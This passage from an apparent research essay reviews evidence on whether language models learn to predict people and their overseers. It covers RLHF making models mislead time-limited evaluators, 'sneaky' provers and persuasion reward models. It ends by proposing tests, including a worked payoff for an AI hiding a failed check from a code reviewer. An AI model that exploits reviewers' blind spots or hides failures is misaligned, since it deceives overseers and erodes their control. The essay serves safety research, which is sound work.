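Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The forecast is 0.54/0.90, or a 60% chance that the person accepts. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 would also give 60%, but the model would have put 90% of its probability on tokens that aren't decisions. The researchers therefore dropped a pair of models from a game if either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the decision tokens.

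Each model's score was the correlation between its forecasts and what people did, with acceptance counted as 1 and refusal as 0. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won. The analysis excluded pairs in which neither model reached 0.3.

That threshold is less lenient than it sounds, because people are partly unpredictable. Suppose people accept 70% of the time in half of the situations and 30% of the time in the other half. The true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the decisions one of 0.5, so even a forecaster who knew the probabilities exactly would have a correlation of only

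$$r=\frac{0.2}{0.5}=0.4$$

A forecaster who gave 95% and 90% for the same situations would also have a correlation of 0.4. Correlation measures whether a model assigns higher probabilities when people are more likely to accept, not whether those probabilities are accurate.

### Base models win the repeated games

The table shows how many comparisons the base and post-trained models won, in that order.

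| Game | Human decisions | All rounds | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Matrix games | 3,900 | 81–13 | Not tested | Not tested |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed the filters. Without the filters, they won a smaller share, 380 of 480. The reported p-value, below $10^{-40}$, assumes that the comparisons are independent, but the same models appear in several games and 32 of the 120 pairs come from the Qwen family. Still, base models had the advantage under every combination of filters that the researchers tried.

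In bargaining, the median advantage in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games, it was only 0.04 to 0.11.

The base models had received plain text and the post-trained models their usual chat format, so the format might have caused the difference. The base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format. These ratios are lower than the original 9.7 to 1, so the format may have contributed.

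A more serious concern is that the main prompt put the model in the person's position, so its probabilities might show how it would play rather than how it would expect a person to play. Using chess engines' moves as forecasts had the same problem. The researchers also tried a prompt that asked the model to predict what a participant had decided. In bargaining and negotiation, the only games where this prompt gave usable results, the base models won 105 comparisons against post-trained models and lost 3. Explicitly asking post-trained models for a forecast evidently isn't enough to recover good forecasts.

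### Where post-trained models did better

Post-trained models won more of the first-round comparisons, but only the difference in bargaining was statistically significant. They also won 57 comparisons to 14 on matrix games that people play once with no history, and 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries.

The one-shot result appears to conflict with the paper's scores for individual models. Every listed correlation for these games is within 0.16 of zero, but the filter should have removed any pair in which neither model reached 0.3. If the listed scores are right, none of the models could predict these choices, so it hardly matters which model in a pair scored higher.

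The lottery scores are much higher, and the effect of post-training depends on the model family. It helped the Llama models, but the base model had the higher correlation in 12 of the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters. Qwen2-72B scored 0.81 before post-training and 0.72 after. These results do not support a general claim that post-training improves forecasts of simple choices, especially for stronger models.

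### Approved behaviour, narrower forecasts or less attention to history

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that post-training moves forecasts towards how people should act. This would improve forecasts when people do roughly what theory recommends, and worsen them when people bluff, retaliate or bear a grudge. The paper cites the standard result that training with a reward, and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the base model, raises the probability of responses that raters prefer. The formula for this result has the same form as the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy.

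Suppose a base model gives a 40% chance that a person accepts a low offer. If raters' preferences make the reward for "accept" 1 point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, training raises the forecast to 83%, even though the number of people who accept has not changed.

The account conflates two standards of how people should act. For the repeated games, the standard is behaviour that raters would approve of, such as fairness and cooperation. For the one-shot games, the evidence is that post-trained models' forecasts correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium than base models' forecasts did (0.41 on average, compared with 0.28). These standards conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is to defect. Counting wins also doesn't show whether the post-trained models erred towards fairness or cooperation, which would be a more direct test.

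General damage to the models' abilities would not explain why they improved on lotteries. Post-training tends to narrow a model's range of outputs, so it may have made the forecasts more extreme, but this can't be the whole explanation. In bargaining, Llama-3-70B's correlation with people's decisions fell from 0.35 to −0.36, so the post-trained model tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused. Pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1 while keeping them in the same order would be very unlikely to cause such a large reversal. Poor calibration can't explain it either if the probabilities are all too high by the same amount, since that doesn't affect a correlation.

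I would not rule out a simpler explanation: post-trained models may make less use of what a particular person has already done.

Base models learn only to continue text, and a record of someone's past decisions is a pattern to continue. This would explain why their advantage appears after the first round. It also fits the persuasion results, where base models won 29–2 when the seller knew the product's quality and could lie about it, but only 32–14 when the seller didn't know. The seller's record matters more when the seller can lie. The researchers leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the opponent, using the history or coping with unfamiliar sequences of play.

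### Forecasts that make people too rational

Evidence from gambling choices supports part of the idea that models describe people as they should be. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used 9,831 problems in which people chose between two gambles. For example, someone might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $11. The gamble has the higher expected value, $5.50, but a cautious person might prefer the $5.

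The researchers asked models to predict a participant's choice, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with the option of higher expected value.

| Model and method | Correlation with people's choices | Squared error | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, immediate | 0.53 | 0.114 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-70B, with reasoning | 0.62 | 0.163 | 0.80 |
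| GPT-4-Turbo, immediate | 0.60 | 0.137 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with reasoning | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o's forecasts with reasoning were even closer to expected value (correlation 0.94). When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Reasoning improved both models' correlations with people's choices but increased their squared errors. With reasoning, a model gave the same answer every time, so its forecast was always 0% or 100%. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.16 even though it is right about which option is more popular. Whether reasoning appears to help or hurt can therefore depend on the measure.

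People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second task, models inferred someone's preferences from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. Psychologists have found that people make such inferences as though others were rational. An evaluator who asks people whether a model's forecasts seem plausible could therefore miss the error, because those people make it too.

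Liu and colleagues tested these 2024 models only after post-training. They suggest that part of the problem may come from training on books and articles, which editors have cleared of mistakes. If so, base models would have the problem too.

### Reasoning training and human responses

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training on a much wider range of tasks. Their dataset, Psych-201, has about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments. They tested Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on held-out participants and measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person did.

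The effect size, $d$, is the average difference between each base model and its post-trained version, divided by the spread of the scores. Post-training made the fit worse by 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and by 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small but appeared in almost every comparison. For instruction-tuned models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

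Unlike correlation, cross-entropy heavily penalises overconfidence. If people choose an option 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% has an average cross-entropy of 0.61, and a forecast of 99% has one of 1.39. Both forecasts have an accuracy of 70%, because both rate the same option as more likely. Binz and colleagues therefore checked accuracy as well. It also fell after post-training, so the models had become not only more certain but also worse at identifying the more likely response.

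The reasoning models had no opportunity to reason before predicting, because the researchers measured the probability of each response at its place in the transcript. The test shows that reasoning training changed the models' immediate forecasts, but a model that first reasoned about the participant might do better or worse.

They found that post-training hurt prediction in every domain, including risky choice, which seems to conflict with the lottery result. The conflict may arise partly because each Psych-201 transcript includes the participant's earlier responses, which can precede even a choice between gambles. The mixture of model families also matters, as the results for the larger Qwen models show.

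Other evidence on reasoning is less clear. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared people's estimates of the payoffs in 121 unfamiliar games with those of several models. The reasoning model o1 came closer than the other language models to both people's estimates and the game-theoretic values. Better reasoning may help models predict people who are themselves trying to work out a correct answer. But o1 differed from the other models in more than its reasoning training, and estimating a payoff isn't the same as predicting a choice. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 models predicted the responses of groups of people. Models that predicted well also tended to be good at knowledge-intensive reasoning, but post-training made models worse at reproducing diverse opinions.

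Reinforcement learning does not necessarily make forecasts worse if it rewards accurate ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a model on people's risky choices. They found that the reasoning the model wrote out causally affected the accuracy of its predictions. A model rewarded for winning a game, however, is not directly rewarded for predicting people accurately.

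### Centaur and training on human choices

Training a model on human choices gives some idea of how much its forecasts can improve. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, an earlier dataset with more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. They kept the original model fixed and trained added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size, to predict the participants' responses but not the surrounding instructions.

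The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama and with models psychologists designed for particular tasks. The last column converts each model's average cross-entropy into the typical probability (geometric mean) it assigned to the person's actual response.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
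| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without this training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted people's decisions better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. Llama came close to those models on average without any special training, which shows how much a language model can learn about people from text. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, as in rock, paper, scissors.

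Predicting new participants in a familiar experiment is a fairly easy test, since a model can learn how people usually respond to it. Centaur also did better than Llama when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets (0.51 compared with 0.63, where lower is better), and on logical reasoning problems, which were left out of its training data (1.65 compared with 1.92). Binz and colleagues (2026) found a further improvement of 0.28 in effect size on experiments that were new to Centaur. So post-training can improve forecasts of people in unfamiliar tasks, at least when it uses a lot of human data.

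In one experiment, participants had to predict the choices of either a person or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur, taking the participant's place, was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the agent. The original participants had also done worse with the agent, and Centaur had learned to respond as participants do, so it may have reproduced their mistakes rather than shown knowledge specific to people.

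Critics question what Centaur's accuracy proves about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating a match in behaviour as a sign of shared mechanisms, and calls for closer examination of the training data. These objections matter less if the aim is only to predict people, since a forecast can be useful whatever produced it. But they become more important if the forecasts must hold outside psychology experiments, because a model that has learned the regularities of those experiments may not predict how a tired overseer reviews a long report.

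Binz and colleagues found that giving models information such as participants' age, nationality and education barely improved predictions about individuals. An overseer's past decisions may be a better guide to their future ones than a description of the overseer.

### Using the same comparison for self-play

None of these studies varied an artificial opponent, so a drop after ordinary post-training doesn't show what self-play would do. The closest comparison among the 120 pairs is between MiMo-7B and its reinforcement-learned version. The correlation with people's decisions fell from 0.43 to 0.18 in bargaining, from 0.36 to 0.31 in persuasion and from 0.35 to 0.22 in negotiation. This is only one pair, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any other training between the two versions.

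To isolate the effect of self-play, researchers would need to save a model immediately before and after it. They would also need a second copy that practised the same game for as long without a responsive opponent, for instance on single positions with known best moves. Without that comparison, any improvement in forecasts might come from understanding the rules better. They should ask for forecasts separately from moves, since self-play might change how the model plays without changing its forecasts. The recorded decisions should also come from games between people. In the records that Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used, a language model made half the moves in each history, and a model that had practised against its own copies might interpret that half more easily.

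## Models trained against model judges and tested on human judges

An overseer usually judges finished work, such as an answer, a program or a proof. If people approve a model's work more often after the model is trained on rewards from an artificial judge, the work may have improved, or the model may have learned to make mistakes that people miss.

A model can learn to produce such mistakes without learning about people. A person with three minutes and a small language model may both lose track of a long, tangled argument. An effect is judge-general if it would appear with almost any judge who lacks the time or skill to check the work, and judge-specific if it depends on the weaknesses or preferences of a particular kind of judge. An effect specific to people is better evidence that the model has learned something about them.

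Many artificial judges are trained on human verdicts, so the rewards they give contain information about people. If a model trained on those rewards then succeeds with human judges, that is only weak evidence of what a model could learn from machines alone.

### Higher approval without better answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. The first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

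In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests. The researchers checked the answers against the verdicts of people who had no time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

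The researchers used three rewards. One came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. Another came from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

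| Reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar questions | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were correct only slightly more often than before. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

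The table also lets us work out where the extra approval went. Let $w$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, $r$ the share that are right and approved, and $c$ the share that are right. The approval rate is $a=w+r$, and the error rate is $e=w+(c-r)$. If $c$ stays the same,

$$\Delta w=\frac{\Delta a+\Delta e}{2},\qquad \Delta r=\frac{\Delta a-\Delta e}{2}$$

With the Chatbot Arena reward, approvals of wrong outputs rose by 8.4 points and approvals of right ones by 1.0. In programming, essentially all of the increase was in approvals of wrong programs. With the reward from similar questions, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while approvals of right ones fell by 4.8. A one-point increase in correctness would change each figure by only half a point.

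The evaluators stayed careful. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before (558 seconds compared with 540). Wen and colleagues had also dismissed applicants who performed badly in a trial, including some who simply agreed with the model, so less careful evaluators might have done worse.

As a control, the researchers trained models by rewarding actual correctness. These models' wrong outputs misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. In the question-answering task, however, the reward depended only on the answer, so the model had no incentive to improve its arguments, and people generally found them unconvincing. The control therefore doesn't separate the effect of a flawed judge from the effect of practising persuasive argument.

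The models probably did not learn anything specific to these evaluators. With the Chatbot Arena ratings, which came from other people doing other tasks, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by about as much as with the verdicts on similar questions. The models' arguments had become more consistent, which would probably help with many judges, human or artificial.

In programming, wrong programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest the model may have learned to predict those tests. But a program that handles easy cases correctly will pass most easy tests, whoever writes them. The wrong programs had also become harder to read, which would hinder almost any judge.

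All three rewards had some human influence. The two reward models learned from human labels, and the programming rule copied a human habit the researchers had observed. The experiment is good evidence that a reward based on limited human judgement can teach a model to exploit those limits, but it doesn't show that a model would discover them by practising with machines. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and came from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

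### A small verifier in place of people

Training against a judge that learned from answer keys rather than human verdicts is a better test of what carries over from machines to people. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used such a judge to make solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check, a property they call legibility.

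A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using the known answers to the problems.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning in two roles, which the prompt assigns. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover should write incorrect ones that it scores highly.

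Both models then return to their starting weights, and the next verifier also trains on solutions from the earlier provers, including the mistakes that fooled earlier verifiers.

Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, including this one. The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}v & \text{if }v>0\text{ and the answer suits the role}\\ -v & \text{if }v>0\text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if }v\le 0\end{cases}$$

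A helpful prover whose solution scores 0.5 above average gains 0.5 points if the solution is correct and loses 0.5 if it isn't. The prover loses 1 point if its solution scores below average, even if the solution is correct, so in either role the prover has to convince the verifier.

The aim is to train a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and cannot be fooled by an incorrect solution from any similar prover (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that these two properties correspond to an equilibrium of an idealised game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover can produce any output. Real models can only approximate this.

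In the main human test, 75 contractors gave almost 16,000 verdicts on solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers plot the contractors' accuracy without stating exact values, but the trends are clear. When the prover had trained only to get correct answers, people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's and far more were correct, though fewer than with training for correct answers alone.

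With the sneaky prover, people's accuracy fell over the rounds. The evidence for this is much weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice alone should have made people more accurate in later rounds, but fatigue could have caused the decline.

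The helpful prover's result shows that training with an artificial judge can change how well people evaluate a model, even when the reward includes no human verdicts. The result may depend heavily on the starting model, which had trained on mathematics written by people. The verifier might mainly have kept the prover close to that style. A small penalty for departing from the starting model can't have done this by itself, since the prover trained only for correct answers had the same penalty and still became hard to follow.

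The most natural explanation is an effect that applies to judges in general, whether models or people. The prover trained only for correct answers began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Small models and people in a hurry would both have trouble with such solutions. But making a judge weaker doesn't always help. Training went similarly with verifiers pretrained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions were poor and hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were mostly correct but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. The researchers acknowledge that badly chosen training settings could explain the failures at both extremes.

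In another version, the prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. In the same flawed pilot, people's accuracy did not change significantly across rounds. So there is little evidence that training a prover to score well with a small verifier is enough to make its solutions easier for people to check.

### Trying the same model on a second judge

Researchers can look for a judge-specific effect by showing a model's output to a judge that had no part in its training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this with two kinds of argument. In debate, two copies of a model defend different answers to a question about a story. In consultancy, a single model defends an assigned answer, which is right half the time. The judge can read only the passages of the story that the models quote.

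The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained further on human verdicts from earlier debates. The debaters trained by self-play, and their reward was the judge's confidence in their answer. No people judged the trained models.

After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version before self-play. The judge also chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often when the trained model debated itself. The consultant became more convincing too. The judge agreed with it about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not clearly change.

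Arnesen and colleagues then replaced the judge with an ordinary GPT-4o. Across versions saved during training, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They infer that the debaters had learned ways of arguing that work more generally, while the consultants had learned what appealed to one particular judge. The debaters' growing use of quotations supports this, because evidence from the story should help with any judge. Having an opponent may also make it harder to win with repetition or unsupported claims.

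The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they show whether two judges rank the saved versions similarly, not whether training raised the win rate equally with both. GPT-4o may also tend to agree with consultants, as GPT-4-Turbo did before its further training, when it sided with them 72% of the time. That would leave less room for win rates to vary, which could lower the correlation. Both judges are also GPT-4 models from the same company, so an effect that carries over from one to the other might still depend on weaknesses they share.

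The same problem affects assistants trained with simulated users. *CollabLLM* (2025) used simulated conversations to estimate how each reply would affect the rest of an exchange, and rewarded the model based on those estimates. In a study with 201 people, the method increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. This held-out test on people is encouraging, but it doesn't show which features of the simulated user led to the improvements.

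Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, varied only the simulated user. One was a language model told to play a person, and the other was the same model further trained on the users' side of real conversations with chatbots. In both cases, two other language models scored the conversations, and these scores determined the assistant's reward.

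The researchers then paired the assistants with users not seen in training, including a second fine-tuned user based on later conversations. They also had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants at once and choose the better reply at each turn. The table gives the model judges' scores out of 100 and how often people chose each trained assistant over the untrained one.

| Assistant's training | With role-playing user | With fine-tuned user | With second fine-tuned user | Preferred by people |
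|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user and about 12 with the fine-tuned simulated users, which were unfamiliar to it. By this measure, about 8 of the 20 points were specific to its training partner. Despite the gain with unfamiliar simulated users, people had no detectable preference for this assistant over the untrained one.

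A likely reason is that the researchers changed the user but not the judges. An assistant that has learned what those two judges reward can score higher with any user, even if people prefer different responses. The researchers also used different model judges on WildBench, a benchmark based on real users' requests. The trained assistant beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons, so some of its improvement carried over to new judges. But the advantage was small, and the tasks differed from those in the human study.

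Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants with several simulated users as a practical substitute for testing with people. Their results show why it would be wise to vary the judges too. Simulated users correctly identified the better of the two trained assistants, which people also preferred (57.3%), but they greatly overstated how much the other had improved.

As with the cloned humans in Overcooked, the fine-tuned user may have been the better training partner because it resembled people, or just because it was less cooperative and less predictable. Giving the role-playing user varied personas, such as an impatient one, also helped. The resulting assistant beat the untrained one in 61.3% of WildBench comparisons, compared with 68.4% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. The people in this study chose what they preferred, so we can't tell from their choices whether training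 had made an assistant's mistakes harder for them to notice.

### Output that changes with the judge

The models trained by Wen, Kirchner, Arnesen and their colleagues had no information about who would judge an answer, so they could learn habits that suited judges in general but couldn't adjust to an individual judge.

A large study of political persuasion did give some models this opportunity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far British adults' opinions moved after they discussed political issues with language models. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 of these conversations, to predict how persuasive a reply would be. In later studies, a persuader model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. The persuader's own weights didn't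 change, so whatever the system had learned about people was in the reward model and came from human data.

Choosing replies this way added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open-weight Llama models. For models that companies had already trained extensively, it added only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. A simple formula shows why this would reduce the benefit. If the effects of the possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the actual effects, picking the best of $k$ replies adds on average

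$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where $m_k$ is about 1.6 for 12 replies and 1.9 for 20. Halving the variation between replies would halve the benefit, even if the reward model understood people just as well.

Information about the individual did very little to make models more persuasive. The researchers gave persuaders the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. They also trained persuaders and reward models with nine further details, such as age and party affiliation. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Replies with more factual claims generally persuaded people more. But the reward model that made the Llama models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, by 2.2 percentage points.

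Most of what worked therefore seems to have worked on people in general. This doesn't show that it would also work on artificial judges, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try the same persuaders on artificial targets. The personal details also covered people's opinions and backgrounds rather than how they check claims, which would probably matter more with an overseer.

To test for judge-specific learning, researchers could deliberately give judges different weaknesses. For example, one group could have tools to check calculations but no access to sources, and another could have the sources but no way to check calculations. The model would write some answers for each group, and both groups would judge all the answers.

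Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of wrong answers written for group $i$ that group $j$ accepts. The advantage of writing for the right group is

$$S=\frac{(a_{11}-a_{21})+(a_{22}-a_{12})}{2}$$

Suppose both groups accepted 30% of wrong answers before training. If each group now accepts 50% of wrong answers, regardless of which group they were written for, $S$ is 0. If each accepts 60% of the wrong answers written for it and 40% of those written for the other group, the average is still 50%, but $S$ is 20 points. In the second case, the model adapts its answers to exploit each group's particular weakness.

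Even this wouldn't show that the model had learned about people. A language model judging without access to sources might accept the same answers as people without sources. The trained model would then have learned what a judge can't check, which is useful for getting past an overseer but isn't specific to human ones. Giving artificial judges the same restrictions as the human judges would reveal this. If an effect appeared with people but not with equally restricted models, it would be better evidence that the model had learned about human judgement, even if its output was the same for everyone.

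The model should also learn about each group only from its past verdicts, because a description of the opponent made forecasting much easier in the hide-and-seek game.

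## Which results would show a transferable model of overseers

None of the experiments so far trained a model against artificial opponents and then measured whether the model got better at predicting the people who oversee it. To design such a test, we first need to know how an overseer differs from an opponent.

Take a person who reviews code from an AI system. An opponent can only make moves within the game, but the reviewer can reject the code, take away the system's access to files or alert developers, who may retrain the system. This authority changes which forecasts are useful. Suppose that hiding a failed check would earn the system 1 point if the reviewer missed it and cost 20 points if the reviewer found it. If $q$ is the probability that the reviewer finds it, the expected payoff is

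$$(1-q)-20q=1-21q$$

so hiding it pays only if $q$ is below about 5%. In hide-and-seek, a player only had to know which side of 50% the opponent's probability fell. Here the difference between 2% and 10% decides the matter.

The rules of a game usually fix what each player can see, but a reviewer may start with a summary and a few changed files, then decide whether to open the full log. To predict the verdict, the system has to predict what the reviewer will look at and how they will react to it.

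The system and the reviewer also have less reason to compete, because both usually benefit when the code works. A system can therefore get approval by doing good work, without modelling the reviewer, so a test needs some cases where the work most likely to win approval isn't the best work.

Reviewers also follow instructions. If a checklist tells them to reject code without tests, a model that has read the checklist can predict many rejections without knowing anything about people. A fair baseline is a short program that applies the checklist exactly. Knowledge of people would help a model predict when reviewers depart from the checklist, for instance by skipping the last items on a long list.

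Like a human overseer, an automated grader can have authority, a limited view and instructions to follow, so a model could learn a lot about oversight without learning anything specific to people.

### One starting model and two kinds of training

Developers would save a model and train two copies of it. One copy would practise a game such as bargaining against artificial opponents. The other, the control, would get the same amount of training on the same game without opponents. Researchers would then test the saved model and both copies with people and artificial partners that had played no part in the training.

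Let $H$ be the average score with people and $A$ the average score with artificial partners. The subscript 0 marks the model before training, $C$ the competitive copy and $S$ the control. The gains from competitive training, net of the control's gains, are

$$N_H=(H_C-H_0)-(H_S-H_0),\qquad N_A=(A_C-A_0)-(A_S-A_0)$$

and the part of the gain that is specific to people is

$$G=N_H-N_A$$

The numbers in this table are invented. The score is the percentage of the partner's decisions that the model forecasts correctly.

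| Model | With people | With artificial partners |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 62 |
| Control | 63 | 66 |
| Competitive copy | 69 | 68 |

Here $N_H$ is 9 − 3 = 6 points, $N_A$ is 6 − 4 = 2 points, and $G$ is 4 points. A study that tested only the competitive copy with people would have reported a gain of 9 points, of which 3 came from practice at the game and 2 from a skill that helped just as much with artificial partners.

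The starting scores cancel out, so $N_H$ equals $H_C-H_S$. We still need them to see whether either copy got worse. If the control had fallen to 54 and the competitive copy had stayed at 60, $N_H$ would also be 6, even though competitive training had not raised the score.

$N_H$ and $G$ measure different things. If $N_H$ were 6 and $G$ were 0, the model would have gained a general skill that also works on people. This should concern its developers just as much as a skill specific to people, because the model could predict its overseers either way. A positive $G$ would show that some of what the model learned was specific to people.

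The subtraction in $G$ makes sense only if a point represents the same improvement in modelling for artificial partners and people. If artificial partners are more predictable, the same improvement may add more points with them. Researchers could divide each gain by the difference in score between a constant forecast and the best available predictor for that kind of partner. A gain of 3 points out of a possible 15 would then count the same as a gain of 6 out of a possible 30.

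### How many people it would take

Suppose separate groups of people meet the two copies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people, where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. Detecting it would take 393 people per group, or 786 in all, and detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many. Carroll and colleagues divided 60 people among three agents in Overcooked. With 20 people per group and one score per person, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations.

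Detecting $G$ takes more people than detecting $N_H$ when part of the gain is general. In the invented example, $G$ is 4 points and $N_H$ is 6, so an equal chance of detecting $G$ requires at least $(6/4)^2=2.25$ times as many people. The tests with artificial partners add little uncertainty because researchers can easily repeat them thousands of times.

The test needs far fewer people if it uses recorded decisions, because both copies can forecast the same people. If the copies' scores for each person have a correlation of 0.8, 79 people are enough to detect a small effect in $N_H$. Extra decisions from the same person help less than extra people. In the data for *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, 195 people made ten decisions each in the prisoner's dilemma. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, those 1,950 decisions would carry about as much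 information as 700 independent ones.

More participants can't make up for having only one pair of trained copies, because another training run might turn out differently. Researchers should repeat the training several times with different random seeds.

### The results that would be needed

A higher score with people isn't enough. Each of the following results would rule out another explanation:

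- The competitive copy forecasts overseers' recorded decisions better than the control does, and better than a program that just applies their instructions. This rules out a gain that comes only from better play or from people adapting to the system.
- Its behaviour follows its forecasts. For example, it explains a change more fully when it expects the reviewer to misunderstand. This rules out knowledge that it can state but doesn't use.
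- True facts about an overseer, such as which files they have opened, improve its forecasts and choices, and shuffled facts from other overseers' sessions don't. This rules out a benefit from merely mentioning the overseer.
- Its forecasts stay the same when researchers change names or layout, and change when the reviewer gains access to the full log. This rules out many superficial shortcuts.
- The advantage holds with new people, and with overseers as well as opponents. This rules out knowledge of one group or one game.

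The second result is hard to measure because asking for a forecast can change what a model does next. Xie and colleagues compared prompts that asked only for an action with prompts that first asked for a strategy estimate, a forecast and the best reply. Against the second-order learner, the longer format raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points per match. Against the program that repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss, the longer format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider, although other differences between the Qwen prompts may have contributed. Researchers would need some trials in which the model acts without first stating a forecast.

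The comparison of base and post-trained models is a useful precedent for the fourth result. It was repeated under ten ways of framing or arranging the prompt, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. A difference between the competitive copy and the control should persist under similar changes to the prompt.

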